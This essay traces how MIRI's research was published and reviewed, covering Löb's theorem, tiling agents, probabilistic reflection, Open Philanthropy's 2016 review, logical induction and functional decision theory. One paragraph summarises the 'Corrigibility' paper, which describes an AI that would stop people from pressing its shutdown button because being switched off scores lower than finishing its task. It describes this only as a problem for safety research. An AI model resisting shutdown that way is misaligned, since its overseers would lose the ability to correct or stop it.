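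Unlike Wang and Goertzel, most AI researchers did not work on human-level AI, and many thought the whole subject a distraction. The main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes the panel as regretting a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". In January 2013 a Cambridge philosopher, Huw Price, wrote about the dangers of the singularity in the *New York Times*, and the AI researcher Eyal Dechter replied in a blog post, *Is AI scary?* (Dechter, 2013). Dechter had spent many months struggling to create an AI algorithm, and wrote that he was "not remotely worried". Because he was replying to a newspaper article, better papers from MIRI could have changed his mind only if he had come across them.

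Citations may not have mattered much to Yudkowsky. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013), he said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project 30 years later and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the people who built a safe AI would have to be far more concerned about the danger from the start than any AI project was in 2013. If he was right, MIRI needed a few committed researchers more than it needed citations from the rest of the field. His view makes su3su2u1's measure less fair to him, but it is hard to reconcile with MIRI's claim that attention from well-known AI researchers was a sign of success.

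Some scholars studied the believers rather than the argument. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, who teaches religious studies, compared the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one, and people leave their weak bodies for better ones. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* cited a passage from an article called *The Singularity as Religion* as evidence that the institute ought to publish.

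The comparison to religion suits the early Singularity Institute, which hoped to bring about the Singularity as soon as it could, better than it suits the later work. Yudkowsky came to expect that a superintelligent AI would destroy everyone unless people first solved a difficult technical problem, and faith in the future would not help them solve it. A likeness to religion doesn't show that a forecast is wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether people believe the forecast because of the evidence or because they find it exciting. Refereed papers were one way for the institute to answer that question.

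### Recent philosophy

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, published one of the fullest recent attacks on the intelligence explosion in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal. He mainly targets Chalmers's paper and Bostrom's book, which he treats as the two leading philosophical defences of the idea. He names the Singularity Institute as a place that made the idea a main subject of research, citing a work by Yudkowsky from 2013, the year *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* appeared. He does not engage with any of Yudkowsky's arguments when he sets out the idea and his first objections to it. He takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the volume that contained the institute's chapters.

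Thorstad objects to the speed of growth that the idea requires. If a machine's intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In a model of Bostrom's, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs very strong evidence, since fast growth often slows down. World population had been growing faster and faster when a famous model in 1960 predicted that it would be infinite by 2026.

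He also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of 18, and companies made up the difference by spending far more. A self-improving AI might run into the same problem.

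Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about diminishing returns in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Philosophers who know the debate only through Chalmers and Bostrom may never see that exchange, although it bears directly on whether figures for drugs and computer chips are a good guide to a machine that redesigns itself.

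## Whether the unrefereed technical work held up

Between 2010 and 2015, MIRI released most of its technical reports without outside referees, so readers had to find other ways to check them. Low citation counts show that few academics used MIRI's mathematics, but it could still be correct. Even su3su2u1 found MIRI's papers on logic interesting and thought their main result looked right, but wasn't confident of catching a subtle mistake.

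Much of MIRI's later work built on ideas introduced in two 2013 reports, both about how a machine that reasons by proof could trust its own reasoning.

### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's researchers wanted to know how an AI could rewrite itself and keep its original goals. They studied an idealised agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe. The agent can't work out in advance everything a better version of itself will do, because if it could, it would have little need for the new version. So before building the new version, it needs a general reason to trust that version's proofs.

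The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians can code proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about what T proves. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ, so T cannot prove this natural principle for every statement φ.

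Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove φ. Since the enlarged system is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ, it can also prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel had shown that only an inconsistent system can do that, so the assumption that φ is false contradicts T. Therefore, T proves φ.

Now consider an agent A that wants to build a successor B, where both rely on T:

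1. A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
2. B will follow the same rule.
3. A can prove that if B takes some action, B must have found a proof in T that the action is safe.
4. To approve B, A has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", including for actions A has never examined.
5. By Löb's theorem, A can do this in T only for actions that it can already prove safe without B's help.

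A could add the missing step to its axioms and then trust a successor that uses T. But A's own system would now be stronger than T, and A could not trust a successor that uses this stronger system. If A started with 100 such additions, each built on the last, each new version would have one fewer. After 100 rewrites, the latest version would use only T and could not approve a successor that also uses T.

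Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a report for mathematicians. A "tiling" agent approves a successor very like itself, which approves another in turn, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. They found technical ways to avoid the difficulty but said these were only partial solutions, and they had only a crude solution for agents that reason with probabilities.

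One LessWrong reader asked why humans had to solve this problem, since an AI that cared about its goals would refuse to rewrite itself until it had found a safe method. Another replied that such a cautious AI would do nothing useful, so people would instead build a kind that worked but that they understood less well. That reply is a reason to want a theory of self-modification, but it doesn't show that the theory should be about proofs.

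Researchers still use the report but have moved away from its method. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem as real but looks for a solution in agents that reason with probabilities. It says that work on agents that must prove things had run into "serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem", and it credits Stuart Armstrong of FHI with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile, and the paper sketches some basic tiling results for them.

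### Probability instead of truth

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent language rich enough to express arithmetic can define which of its own sentences are true. If a language could, it could also express the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) released a proposal by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, and summarised the usual responses to Tarski. Most logicians discuss the truth of one language in a second, stronger one. Others accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but then the language cannot identify those sentences, which include many useful statements about the language itself.

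Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. In his scheme, a function P gives every sentence a probability, and the language has a symbol for P, so its sentences can be about their own probabilities. P must satisfy a reflection condition for every sentence φ and all numbers a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.**

In words, if the probability of φ really lies between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

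In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" to explain how this avoids the paradox.

- If the system gives G a probability of 20%, the condition makes it certain that this probability lies between, say, 10% and 25%. It is then certain that G is true and should have given it 100%.
- If it gives G 50%, it is certain that the probability is above 40%. It is then certain that G is false and should have given it 0%.
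- If it gives G exactly 30%, it is certain only that the probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any other margin around 30%, however narrow. It does not know which side of 30% the number falls on. It can give a 30% chance to "slightly below", which is the same probability it gives G, and there is no contradiction.

Tarski's argument depends on the language assigning each sentence an exact value, true or false. Here the system can only approximate its own probabilities, though to any desired precision.

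The four researchers also had to show that one function P could satisfy the condition for every sentence at once. For each candidate P, they considered the set of all probability functions that assign probability 1 to the relevant facts about P. A standard result, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that at least one candidate belongs to its own set. This proves that a suitable P exists but gives no way to calculate it.

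The scheme has some odd consequences. One reader considered the sentence "This sentence has probability zero." Its probability can't be above zero, because the system would then assign probability one to that fact and so probability zero to the sentence. The probability is therefore zero, and the system assigns probability one to the sentence being false, which means assigning probability one to the claim that the sentence's probability is positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction. Christiano agreed. He also told another reader that the reflection condition holds for every sentence, but the system assigns probability zero to the general statement that it does.

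More seriously for MIRI's purposes, the condition doesn't guarantee good decisions. A reader imagined an agent choosing between a sure $5 and a bet that pays $10 if a certain sentence is false. The sentence says that its own probability is below 10%, so the agent gives it exactly 10%, and the bet is worth $9 on average. But an agent that is almost certain it won't take the bet can believe nearly anything about what would happen if it did. It might believe the sentence would then probably be true, value the bet at less than $5, and turn it down. Another commenter had run into similar problems while trying to use the theory. Yudkowsky had warned in his post that they had not yet shown whether the theory overcame the Löbian obstacle.

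### Week-long workshops and public drafts

Christiano brought his idea to MIRI's first mathematics workshop, in November 2012. According to Yudkowsky, the four participants spent the week proving that one version after another could not work or would not help with self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that seemed to work. The group also worked on the tiling report at the workshop and returned to it in April 2013.

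The workshops soon became more frequent and drew more outsiders. MIRI (2013) announced its first Oxford workshop for 23–29 November. Another followed in mid-December, and MIRI had confirmed Nate Ackerman, a Harvard logician, as a participant. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, attended the December workshop and wrote about it on his blog.

One problem at MIRI's December 2013 workshop was how a machine should estimate the chance that an unproved mathematical statement is true. If a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, a sensible method should give a 90% chance that it holds for an arbitrary number in that range. Abram Demski's method, the best proposed by then, did not. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to reach even draft form, so the participants wrote up seven results within days, in what *Results from MIRI's December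 workshop* (2013) called "quick and somewhat dirty form".

MIRI asked LessWrong readers for comments on the truth paper and got detailed ones. One reader noticed that the main theorem, as stated in the draft, was trivial. The paper adds a symbol for the probability function P to a language L, making a larger language, L′. The reflection condition should have covered every sentence in L′, but the draft had L instead. Sentences in L can't mention probabilities, so this version left out all the paradoxical ones, and a function that gave every sentence 0 or 1 would satisfy it. A commenter checked the proof and found that it established the stronger result for L′, and that the mistake was a missing prime mark in the statement.

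Other readers questioned a step in the argument about contradictions and asked whether the symbol for P could appear in the axioms of set theory. Christiano accepted some of the corrections, and a revised draft was online by 26 March, four days after MIRI announced the paper.

Good referees would have raised many of the same points. But the commenters chose which parts to check, and nobody had to confirm that the whole proof was sound. Christiano also posted each new version at the same web address, so later readers could not easily tell which objections still applied. One commenter found others discussing an equation that was not in the copy he had read.

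The paper reached professional logicians. MIRI reported that Christiano presented it at Harvard's logic seminar in October 2013. Catrin Campbell-Moore, a philosopher, cited the draft in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, which the *Review of Symbolic Logic* published in 2015. She chose a different solution, in which the language has a truth predicate as well as probabilities and uses it to express what a system knows about its own beliefs. A specialist thought the draft worth citing, but that does not mean the journal's referees checked Christiano's proof.

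Nate Soares, then a software engineer at Google, worked through the paper twice in 2013. He wrote *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* to expand the parts he had found confusing or too brief. MIRI hired him the following year.

### Proofs that fail in the writing

In October 2014 several mathematicians discussed in the comments on *Tumblr on MIRI* whether it mattered that MIRI left results as drafts. A research mathematician who posted as Jadagul thought formal publication was less important than writing a proof out in full, because "a surprising and sad number of proofs disintegrate" at that stage. Another commenter recalled a conference where researchers talked over drinks about proofs they had lost this way, and said that everyone there had at least one such story and the famous researchers had dozens.

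Douglas Knight disagreed. He had seen many results fail years after publication, but had never seen one fail during the write-up if its author was capable of interesting work. In his experience, other people found the errors by trying to understand the result. A commenter replied that Knight might not hear about failures during the write-up, since authors seldom publish failed proofs or like to talk about them.

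They considered Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Nick Katz, a colleague refereeing the manuscript, asked questions that exposed a gap, and Wiles needed more than a year to repair it. Jadagul wasn't sure whose side this supported. Katz found a gap that Wiles had missed, as Knight would expect, but he needed a full manuscript to find it.

Refereeing does not remove all errors either. Ilya Shpitser said that published papers by very strong authors often contain mistakes, including some of the papers by Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on causation. He also cited Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist who was so worried about errors in proofs that he began developing ways to check them by computer.

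Jadagul thought MIRI had a particular duty to write its proofs properly. A mathematician with a strong record can sometimes say that the details will clearly work out and leave them to others. But MIRI argued that nobody's judgement about a superintelligent AI was good enough without a proof, so it could hardly ask readers to rely on its own judgement.

### The reports that reached referees

MIRI's researchers did submit some of the work, usually in a shorter form.

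| Work | First version | Refereed version by 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Timeless Decision Theory" | Report, 2010 | None, but an article on the theory that replaced it appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |
| "Tiling Agents" | Report, 2013 | None |
| "Definability of 'Truth'" | Draft, 2013 | None |
| "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" | Report, 2013 | Shorter paper at an AI workshop, 2014 |
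| "Corrigibility" | Report, 2014 | Workshop on AI and ethics, 2015 |
| "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" | Report, 2014 | Shorter paper at the conference on artificial general intelligence, 2015 |
| "Reflective Oracles" | Preprint, 2015 | Shorter paper at a conference on logic and rationality, 2015 |

The work on cooperation uses Löb's theorem to get two programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem they can then prove that both cooperate, which resolves the apparent circularity. Under earlier schemes, programs cooperated only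 with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in the code could prevent cooperation.

This argument assumes that the programs have unlimited time to search for proofs. A MIRI researcher later extended it to programs with limited time and memory. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading logic journal, published the result after peer review in 2019, about six years after this line of work began in the workshops.

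In "Corrigibility", Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. An AI that values finishing its task at 100 and being shut down at 0 has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Armstrong had suggested giving it 100 when someone presses the button, which would make it indifferent. But it would then have no reason to keep the button working, or to put one on the machines it builds. Soares and his colleagues examined several proposals, found that none did everything they wanted, and left the problem open.

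Other researchers' use of "Corrigibility" probably mattered more to the paper than the workshop's light review. At a refereed conference in 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented a paper on AIs that people can safely interrupt. In 2017, researchers at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, analysed the off switch as a game between a human and a robot. Both papers cited "Corrigibility", and its title became the usual name in AI safety research for the property it describes.

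### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside test came in 2016, when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its best work from the previous 18 months and arranged its own reviews. It asked for work by newer staff, partly to see what another hire might contribute and partly to avoid papers by Christiano, who was one of its technical advisers. MIRI sent five items:

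- a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a computer program that checks proofs, which had already appeared at the 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving;
- an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on estimating answers that are too hard to calculate;
- two 2016 papers, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, on related questions about uncertainty and learning;
- an unpublished result on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

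Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, but found only one outside reviewer with the right background for the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. No outsider reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy reviewed it after hearing a presentation.

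The outside academics helped judge how much progress MIRI had made. The advisers also considered whether solving these problems would make advanced AI safer. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand that second question, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their views.

The reviewers generally found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and disagreed widely about Kosoy's draft. The advisers compared all the reviewed work to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and thought that a student with a supervisor would do much better. Seven people were named as authors on the four written papers, and MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. That compares poorly with the advisers' estimate, although the comparison is rough because some of the seven worked elsewhere or gave MIRI only part of their time.

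The advisers mostly did not think these problems were crucial to AI safety. They strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, the method behind most recent AI systems. Open Philanthropy considered its judgement of the work's relevance especially tentative. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

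The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. They had programmed a proof checker to move from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself. Löb's theorem prevents a system from doing this with its own axioms alone, so they added a strong assumption from set theory. The paper was the only one of the five that had already passed review at a demanding conference, and software had checked its proofs. This fits the view that refereeing and quality went together, but it is only one paper, and Kumar was a specialist in such software at Cambridge.

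The reviews provide less evidence about whether MIRI's theorems were correct. Open Philanthropy mainly complained that the results were modest and might not matter. It also did not review the 2013 reports on tiling and truth.

Before the reviews, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed unless they had much more time for discussion, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that is right, the poor ratings are weaker evidence against the research, but outsiders also had no practical way to find out whether it was good. MIRI wrote further comments after the reviews, and told Open Philanthropy that logical induction was more impressive than its earlier work.

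Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Besides its doubts about the research, it worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and little experience of machine learning. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject. It gave the $500,000 partly because it thought it might have underestimated the research and that MIRI deserved support for being early to describe the problem of giving AI the right values. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review, and it wanted more people, with more varied ideas, to work on AI safety.

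MIRI's confidence in logical induction turned out to be justified. Garrabrant and his colleagues released it as a long paper in September 2016, and a shorter version passed peer review at a conference on rationality and knowledge in 2017. They imagined a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements, with prices set so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits from limited losses. The prices serve as probabilities. For a series of sentences like Yudkowsky's example, they settle towards 30%. A computer could in principle calculate them, which was not true of the 2013 scheme. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

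### Timeless decision theory and its referees

Yudkowsky's decision theory took longer to reach a journal. The Singularity Institute published his report "Timeless Decision Theory", which runs to more than 100 pages, in 2010. It deals with puzzles like Newcomb's problem, in which a being that is very good at predicting people offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the being predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

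Many philosophers accept causal decision theory, the view that you should choose the act that causes the best results. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes, because they are already full or empty when you choose. But if the being predicts correctly 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000.

Under evidential decision theory, another established view, you choose the act that would be the best news about the world. That means taking one box, but the theory fails in other cases. Suppose a gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, and gum slightly protects the throat. On this view, chewing gum is bad news because it suggests that you have the gene, so you shouldn't chew it, even though it would help your throat.

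Yudkowsky proposed that you should choose as if you were deciding the result of your calculation everywhere it is run. In Newcomb's problem, the being predicted your choice by running much the same calculation, so your choice and its prediction go together, and you should take one box. In the chewing gum problem, the gene didn't run your calculation, so you can chew the gum.

The institute had hired Rachael Briggs to write a journal article on the theory, but the article does not appear on MIRI's list to 2015. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares posted "Functional Decision Theory", a paper on a new version of the theory, and submitted it to a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, was one of the referees. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round of revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published his criticisms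 on his blog in December 2018 because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why philosophers had not taken up the theory.

Schwarz thought the paper on functional decision theory made a significant point but was unclear, poorly connected to earlier work and weakly argued. He also thought the theory was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that people who followed it would do better than others, and Schwarz offered a counterexample. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore tells him to have children. A man in his position who followed causal decision theory would have none and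 be happier.

Schwarz's other main objection was that the theory requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function gave a different answer from the one it does give. This is like working out what would happen if 7 + 5 were 13, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no general account of how to do it.

In 2019 William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, published his own criticism of functional decision theory on LessWrong. In his example, you can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and the right-hand box costs $100 to take. A predictor that almost never errs put the bomb there because it expected you to choose the right-hand box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box anyway, since people who would do so almost never find a bomb in it. The theory's defenders accept this and say that the best policy can go badly in very rare cases. An academic critic could therefore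 reach the theory's supporters on their own forum, and they could answer him there, but unlike a referee, he could not stop the paper from appearing.

In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on the theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. The title comes from a puzzle that philosophers had discussed since the 1970s. Death tells you in Damascus that he will come for you tomorrow, and he has already predicted where you will be. You can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, you should flee if you intend to stay, because Death is probably waiting in Damascus, but once you intend to flee, you should stay, because he is probably in Aleppo. Levinstein and Soares argued that Death's prediction will match your decision whatever you choose, so you should stay and save the money.

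Levinstein and Soares's article is about 30 pages long. It starts from a puzzle its readers already knew, compares the new theory with both established ones, and acknowledges that a complete version needs a theory of what would follow if a calculation had a different result. Not all of these improvements came from referees, since the draft posted in March 2017, more than a year before Schwarz published his report, already had this form. One of the two knew how philosophers write, and they wrote the article for philosophers from the start.

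The same theory was missing from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory in 2009. Eleven years of forum posts, technical reports and referees' comments had made the gap easier to see, but nobody had filled it.
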